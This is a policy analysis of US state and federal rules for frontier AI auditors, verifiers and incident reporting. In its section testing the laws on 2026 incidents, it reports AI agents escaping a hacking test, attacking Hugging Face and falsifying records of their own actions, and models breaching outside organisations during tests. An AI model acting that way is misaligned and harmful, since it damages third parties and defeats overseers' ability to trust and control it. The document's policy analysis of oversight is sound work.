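Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. This seems right for published documents. A company can use much the same framework in Illinois as in California, and people in Texas can read an audit report published for Illinois.

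The fines differ much more than the duties do. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, while $1 million is about half an hour's revenue. A fine that small would not by itself make anyone delay a profitable model. The state laws may still have some effect, because a court finding that a company broke its own safety promises would embarrass it and help people who sue it for other reasons.

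A federal rule could replace some of these duties. California can accept a federal standard for incident reports that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits. The White House accord of September 2026 mentions outside auditors but is voluntary, so it does not meet Illinois's condition.

### Rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates people who offer certain audits, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some of them as especially qualified. Neither law requires developers to be audited. California, Illinois and Virginia are the three states in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but only Illinois has created a duty to be audited. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license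 auditors.

#### AB 1405: registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would count. A test of whether a model deceives its users probably wouldn't, so some of the best-known AI evaluators may never need to register. METR's possible second assessment at OpenAI, which would cover the company's monitoring, might count if OpenAI's framework promises that monitoring.

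To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency a description of its services, its qualifications and its standard procedure, with trade secrets removed if necessary. The agency publishes this, along with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must also follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
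- They may not evaluate their own work. If a developer used Apollo Research's monitoring product, for instance, Apollo could not audit that part of its controls.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

The twelve-month bar covers only the period before an audit. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed this. An auditor can therefore sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the developer days later. The bar that legislators removed was probably the more useful of the two, because an auditor may already hope for that job while writing the report. Legislators may have feared that few engineers would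 become auditors if it meant waiting a year to join the best-paying employers in their field.

The audit report must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies for each weakness, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in her access. She signs a statement that she followed the law. The list of gaps may be the most useful part, since METR and Transluce have both shown how much readers can learn from the terms of an investigation.

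AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The agency will tell the public who the auditors are but not what they found.

Auditors must keep their reports, and the documents needed to justify them, for at least ten years. This could be difficult for an auditor who wants to use one audit to comply with two states' laws, because Illinois lets developers forbid her to copy or keep their material. If someone challenges her conclusion in 2035, she may have no evidence to support it. The developer could solve the problem by storing a sealed copy of the material, but neither law requires this.

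Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem. This makes a false audit report riskier for the auditor, who can't do any of this work in California without a registration. But the agency has no duty to re-check any audits, and outsiders who never see the reports can't complain about them. The auditor's employees could, and the law protects them if they do.

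Licensed accountants can skip the act's independence rules and some of its reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards, and their existing state board investigates complaints about them. Those standards are older and more detailed than the act's rules, so the exemption is not obviously a loophole. But the profession developed them for financial accounts, and an accounting firm that knows how to stay independent may still need to hire people who understand AI models.

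#### SB 813: state recognition

SB 813 creates the "independent verification organization," an auditor that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) leaves most of the criteria to the Government Operations Agency, which must consider technical skill, conflicts of interest, and freedom from the assessed company's control. The organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing the organizations.

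Each organization must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The report does not have to include the organization's findings about any company.

Developers have one legal reason to hire such an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but says the quoted phrase is unclear.

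The rule could help either side. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer would cite the audit if it found the agent's safeguards sound, while the hospital would cite it if it warned of the weakness the criminal used and the developer did nothing. A cautious developer might therefore fix the problems an auditor finds, as legislators presumably want, but a cynical one might look for an auditor who writes little down.

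#### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for independent verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The order also brings forward the register of auditors, which AB 1405 did not require until 2029. Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May 2027 in one passage and 1 December 2027 in another, both before the first Illinois audits.

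The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029, because an executive order cannot amend a statute. Until then, auditors can register early to impress clients, but those who would fail the independence rules can keep working without registering. The order also requested stronger measures from a panel of experts, which delivered them in November.

### Testing the laws on the incidents of 2026

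Two incidents from 2026 are a fair test of the reporting rules. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, press coverage from the time, and Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's announcement.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public learned |
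|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | By 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Every deadline in these laws starts when the developer learns something, so none of them would have produced an earlier warning, though better monitoring might have. The same may be true of the breaches during Anthropic's tests, the first of which happened at least three months before the announcement. If Anthropic discovered them only in July, most of the delay was because it hadn't noticed them.

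SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force that summer. Whether it required a report depends on its definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
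4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Neither incident is known to have killed or injured anyone, and there is no sign that either caused anything like $1 billion in damage, so the first three parts don't apply. The fourth might cover the attack on Hugging Face, because some agents falsified records of their own actions in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not lying. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications METR found were small and did not make a catastrophe much more likely. A prosecutor could answer that hundreds of agents breaking out of a test, attacking another company and hiding their tracks is close to what legislators had in mind. I find the prosecutor's argument somewhat better, but OpenAI could easily dispute that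 the falsifications "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If OpenAI discovered the deception on 20 July, its report to California was due by 4 August. Under a 72-hour rule like New York's or Illinois's, it would have been due by 23 July. The public cannot check whether OpenAI sent the report, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first yearly summary will not name companies.

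Anthropic's tests fit the definition less well. The models broke into other organisations' systems, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they deceived Anthropic to do it. New York and Illinois adopted the same kind of definition, so a model can break into three companies without triggering a report to any of the three states. A shorter deadline would not change that. In November, California's experts proposed shortening the deadline to 48 hours and widening the definition of what must be reported, and the wider definition would make more difference.

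The European code comes closest to requiring earlier notice. It gives developers five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, once they know that their model was involved. For the Hugging Face attack, the deadline would have been 25 July. The rule would probably have covered Anthropic's breaches too, if they were serious enough. But the duties apply to models on the European market, and an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August, so a developer that ignored the deadline in July risked little beyond damage to its reputation.

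None of these laws requires a developer to notify an organisation that the developer's model has attacked. Ordinary data breach laws mostly place duties on whoever holds the data, which in this case was the victim. Hugging Face could therefore have been required to warn its users about a break-in, while the AI laws did not require OpenAI to tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

### California's suit against OpenAI

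In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CalMatters says the suit seeks to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, but does not say which law the suit relies on.

SB 53 alone would be a poor basis for such a claim. It penalises a large developer that hides an incident, misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but it does not make the developer liable for damage its agents do. Bonta could use it to argue that OpenAI broke a promise to isolate its agents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. To hold OpenAI liable for the attacks, he would need another law, such as one on computer crime, negligence or unfair business practices. Courts have little experience of applying those laws to software that chose its own target.

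## Proposed rules for AI auditors and disclosure

When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, developers will choose their own auditors and show the state only a redacted report. A bad report will not by itself stop a release. Several proposals from 2026 would change some of this, at least for the largest companies.

### Where the proposals stand

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, has no legal force. It sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels." At level 1, the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum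 for all frontier AI, and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom had requested in September. Four outside experts and the state's emergency office advised the agency. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, and agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sums up the main idea, which is that the state should set baseline standards and companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

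California's recommendations are not binding until legislators act on them, and the earliest date for new bills was 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority," according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, but his promise did not include mandatory audits.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

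The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of duty for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. All would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed independent verification organization, or verifier, to assess them continuously. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier.

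The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Most of California's new recommendations would also be blocked, although the power to shut down a model might survive because the clause does not mention it.

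The proposed American AI Security Act would instead have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has staff who are good at finding security flaws and used to keeping secrets. But it is part of the Defense Department, so its leaders answer to the president, and it rarely publishes what it finds.

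| | Brundage and colleagues | California's recommendations | FRONTIER Act, top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The company, on standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient one | The company, but the state should consider assigning auditors | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | The company, until someone finds a better model | The company, plus a surcharge for public computing | The developer |
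| Who licenses auditors | A nonprofit overseer with government-approved standards | The state | An under secretary in the Commerce Department |
| Who gets the full report | The board and executives, sometimes a regulator | State regulators | The Commerce Department and the developer |
| Who can halt a model | The company | State officials, in an emergency | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

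### Box-ticking and the scope of an audit

The yearly audit in the House of Representatives bill would check only whether a developer kept its promises, much as in Illinois. The licensed verifiers, by contrast, would have to judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate.

If an audit checks only whether a company ran the tests it had promised, two competent auditors should usually agree on the result. But a company can pass such an audit by promising very little. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise," and they want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's.

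Judging adequacy avoids that problem but requires better science than anyone has. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If the law requires a verdict every six months anyway, auditors may fall back on a standard list of tests because following it protects them if something goes wrong.

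The bill treats a developer's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but has no special ability to weigh those failures against benefits such as cheaper software or faster medical research. Politicians should make that choice, but the bill gives it to a private organisation that the developer hires. Congress could instead set a maximum level of risk and ask verifiers only whether a model exceeds it.

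Both the bill and California's report cover only catastrophic risk, which the bill, like SB 53, measures by the harm from a single incident. CalMatters notes that the report omits discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. A chatbot that harmed a thousand children in separate incidents would never reach the bill's threshold. Brundage and colleagues would include such harms, as well as thefts of users' data. California's advisers reply that once the state has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, it will find other kinds of testing easier to organise. Starting with catastrophic risk is reasonable while there are so few auditors, provided legislators return to the other harms later.

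The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model eventually took only 10^25 calculations to train, Congress would have to amend the law before any of these duties applied to it.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

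The argument for letting developers choose their verifiers is that it uses existing specialists. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, praises the bill for drawing on these specialists' expertise and "competitive incentives" while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. A developer can pick a verifier who understands its systems and start work at once.

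The verifiers would compete for about five clients. A verifier that lost one would lose about a fifth of the market, and the remaining developers would know why, so verifiers would be tempted to hide problems. The bill reduces this temptation by letting the Commerce Department order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But it does not say how often the department must do this, whereas the re-checks in the Gujarat experiment covered a random fifth of readings.

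California's report asks the state only to "consider" assigning auditors, though assignment was one of the changes that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest. With five AI developers and perhaps as few verifiers, choosing a new verifier for each developer every year would waste months while the newcomer learned the company's systems. The state could instead assign a verifier for three or four years, and let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. It should choose the verifier at random, so that officials could not use the assignment to favour or punish a company.

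Brundage and colleagues see an urgent need for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The main alternatives are a levy on developers, or a common fund that could also take public or charitable money. Based on the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds, for example, a levy of 0.1% of AI development spending on five very large developers would raise at least $50 million over three years. The fund could pay every verifier a fixed price high enough for careful work, and could also pay for re-checks.

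A levy would not solve the usual problems of lobbying and flat fees, and it would do little to make verifiers independent if developers still chose them. Assigning verifiers to developers is therefore the more important reform.

California's proposed surcharge on audit fees would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. It would make audits slightly more expensive without making auditors more independent. CalCompute might help researchers who now depend on companies for computing power, but it could not give them access to a developer's private models.

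Auditors may also hope for jobs with the developers they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before an auditor joins a developer and before a developer's employee becomes an auditor. California's legislators removed the first of these waiting periods from AB 1405. The FRONTIER Act leaves waiting periods to the Commerce Department's rules on conflicts of interest.

### Licensing verifiers and taking licences away

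Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, claims to have helped invent the licensed verifier about a decade ago. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by one of its staff in the Washington Examiner, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal while those developers race to justify billions in investment. A licence would give verifiers a right to see more, and the risk of losing it would give them a reason not to abuse that right.

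The House of Representatives bill makes that loss fairly likely for a verifier who overlooks a serious problem. The Commerce Department must revoke her licence if a model she verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless she can show that she reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to make. This gives her a strong reason to report faults, but also a reason to recommend dozens of trivial repairs so that her recommendations cover whatever goes wrong.

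The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly risk auditing a model that might contribute to a billion dollars of damage. But under the bill, a merely careless verifier would owe the victims nothing. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practices, and without leaving a gap in liability.

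Licensing can also keep good auditors out. Applicants would have to submit detailed plans for their tests, staff and subcontractors, and the department would have to find every element adequate. A big accounting firm can afford to prepare such an application more easily than a new research group can. If only three verifiers got licences, the department might hesitate to revoke one, because developers would struggle to replace the verifier. To limit this danger, the bill would let verifiers subcontract to specialists and would require Congress's audit office to report every year on barriers to entry and on verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

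It matters just as much who supervises the verifiers. The bill assigns this to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Commerce Department promotes American business, so the arrangement resembles Japan's before Fukushima, when the nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. One critique is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, and the bill's text supports that claim. The bill creates the post in a single definition, gives its holder no fixed term, and provides no money beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

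A government that disliked audits could also keep the audit requirement from taking effect by never licensing a verifier. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for granting a licence. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department first licensed one with room for a client.

Brundage and colleagues would instead put a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" in charge, modelled on the US accounting board that oversees company auditors. The nonprofit could pay better salaries than a government office and change its methods faster, and the government would approve its standards. But recent cuts to the accounting board's budget show that a nonprofit is open to political pressure if officials control its money.

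### Verifiers inside the company

All three main proposals go beyond a visit before each release, though none requires a developer to give outsiders office space. Brundage and colleagues combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest. They think an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. California's proposal would have verifiers work throughout a model's development. The FRONTIER Act would entitle them to prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover models that a developer uses only internally.

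Continuous access would be a big improvement on OpenAI's current contracts, which limit how long assessors can stay and whom they can talk to. A verifier with a legal right of access does not need the developer to invite her back. If the developer limits her access anyway, she must describe the limits in her report.

A verifier who stays with one developer for a long time may come to see the company's problems as its staff do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors for this reason, but the FRONTIER Act does not limit how long a verifier may stay with one developer. The department could add a limit to its licensing rules. A short limit would be hard to meet with so few experts in the field, so it might be better to rotate the team's members every few years and keep the same organisation.

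### Who reads the full report

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer therefore could not read the report before the department does and ask the verifier to soften a finding. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that California's verifiers would also give state regulators their unredacted findings. Both proposals avoid an odd feature of the Illinois law, which lets a developer show the state no more than it shows the public.

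The developer needs a chance to correct mistakes, because a verifier can misread a log. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with rules to stop them from influencing the conclusions. The bill lets the developer respond after the verifier has submitted its report. The developer has 14 days to reply to the verifier and 30 days to send its own report to the department. An error could therefore stand unanswered in a government file for a month, which seems a small enough drawback to accept.

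A more serious objection is that a government office holding details of the weaknesses of the five most advanced developers would be an obvious target for spies. Companies might also be less open with a verifier who must pass everything on. The department could reduce the risk of spying by reading the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices and keeping only its conclusions. Keeping companies candid is harder, but a right to unredacted records would make the verifier less dependent on their candour.

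The bill is inconsistent about whether officials get the full report of the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives them only the redacted report, on request. Another requires a developer who redacts a published document to send the department the full text. The sponsors presumably want the department to have the full report, in which case they should delete the first clause.

#### Incidents

California's advisers would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, but its broader definition of an incident matters more than its deadline. California law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the bill drops that condition. Under the bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by 23 July. Very short deadlines produce some wrong reports because engineers may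 need days to work out what happened, but developers and officials can correct those reports later.

The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential and give Congress and the president only anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028. If an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment, the incident would mostly remain undisclosed, although one of the bill's sponsors, Erin Houchin, said that this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

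### What the public would get

The public would learn the most from the verifiers' regular reports. Within 30 days of receiving one, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, safety or privacy, but only as far as reasonably necessary. It would also have to describe and justify each redaction. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. The public could not request a review, and the bill exempts the department's copies from freedom of information requests.

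Investors and customers might want the reports sooner, while a developer would want time to fix its safeguards before attackers read about the flaws. Thirty days is a workable compromise if the developer can redact the details of a flaw it hasn't fixed. But a redaction could also hide the flaw's existence. The bill also lets developers protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms," and almost any criticism of a safeguard concerns one.

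Aviation mostly avoids this problem by keeping names and recordings confidential and publishing the conclusions. A similar rule would work for AI audits, with developers allowed to redact how a safeguard failed but not the fact that it failed. It would also help to print Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels on the cover of each report. Readers who saw "Level 1" would know that the auditors had relied heavily on what the company told them, even if the rest of the report looked impressive.

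### When a finding forces someone to act

A verifier who finds a weakness under the FRONTIER Act must recommend a repair. The developer must then describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier must say whether that is enough. But the Act does not require the developer to carry out the repair. A developer that didn't could be fined up to $1 million a day if the weakness also violated its own published framework, and it would have to explain itself to the Commerce Department, but it could keep the model on the market.

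There is a good argument against letting every adverse finding block a release. The verifier would in effect license models, and one mistaken test might cost a developer billions. Developers would fight each finding harder, and a cautious verifier might report fewer of them. But private criticism alone changed little at Peach Bottom, so somebody needs the power to intervene when a developer ignores a serious danger.

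Both the bill and California's report reserve this power for emergencies:

- The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on a preliminary judgement that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning one that is present or impending. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order would last up to 45 days. To replace it with a renewable 90-day order, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding.
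- California's officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The emergency office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

The two differ most in what a developer can do about a mistaken order. In California, it could ask a court to suspend the order immediately. Under the federal bill, it would first have to ask the Secretary for a hearing, and courts could not review the 45-day order until a final order had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. This protects the public from a delay in court, but it gives one politician a great deal of power over a few very valuable companies, some of which may have angered the president. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress each order within three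 days and to publish final orders. It also bars the rest of the government, including the president, from restricting models on these grounds in any other way.

### A hypothetical failure a week before release

In this hypothetical example, each proposal has become law or company practice. A week before a very large developer plans to release a model, the auditor tests the filter meant to stop the model from helping anyone make a dangerous virus. The auditor sends ten disguised requests for help, and three get past the filter.

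The developer could fairly object that ten trials are too few. With three failures in ten, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, a criminal who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor repeats the test on Tuesday and is sure by Wednesday that the filter is inadequate.

| | Who learns of it, and how soon | What the public may not see | Who can stop the release |
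|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | The company when the auditor tells it; the board, and perhaps a regulator, when they get the report | Sensitive details | The company |
| California's recommendations | State regulators as well, by whatever deadline legislators set | Whatever legislators exempt | The company; state officials in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary failure | The Commerce Department and the developer, within seven days of Wednesday | The whole of this report | The developer |
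| FRONTIER Act, imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, by Saturday | The 45-day order | The developer; the Commerce Secretary |

Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the auditor's main power is to refuse to certify that a company's safeguards work. This matters if an insurer or a government customer requires an audit, as the paper recommends. If nobody requires one, the board can read the auditor's report and still release the model on schedule.

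The FRONTIER Act's ordinary reporting process is too slow for this case. The verifier's earlier approval no longer holds, and she must file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that it doesn't. If she takes all seven, the report arrives two days after the model's release. The developer then has a week to tell her its plans, and she has another week to judge them. The Commerce Department might not receive the developer's response and her opinion until the model has been on sale for more than three weeks.

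The public might first learn of the failure about seven months later, from a redacted report, because the bill requires developers to publish the verifier's regular reports but not her supplemental ones. The developer must also publish its own report when it releases the model, including the results of risk assessments under its framework. That report should include the failure if the framework covers the verifier's test; otherwise, the developer could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

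The outcome therefore depends on whether the verifier calls the risk imminent. If she does, she must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, in time for an order before Monday. The virus that the filter guards against might kill thousands, but few people have the laboratory skills to use the model's advice, so she may honestly doubt that a catastrophe is imminent. She also knows that the developer can hire someone else next year. But she could lose her licence if she approves the filter and somebody then uses the model to make a weapon.

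California's officials would also have to decide whether the danger was imminent. If they thought it was, they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works, so they might block only the model's help with biology until the filter passed a new test. The incident rule would help only if legislators counted a failed safety test as an incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not escaped. If the NSA had run the test itself under the American AI Security Act, the government would know on Monday, but the public might never find out.

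A modest amendment to the federal bill would deal with most of this. It could require verifiers to report any serious safeguard failure within 72 hours if a release was less than a month away, and let the Commerce Department postpone the release for up to two weeks while a second team repeated the test. Developers could avoid the delay by inviting the verifier to test earlier. But verifiers whose reports could delay a launch would come under more pressure from the company that pays them, so the amendment would work better if the developer did not choose them.
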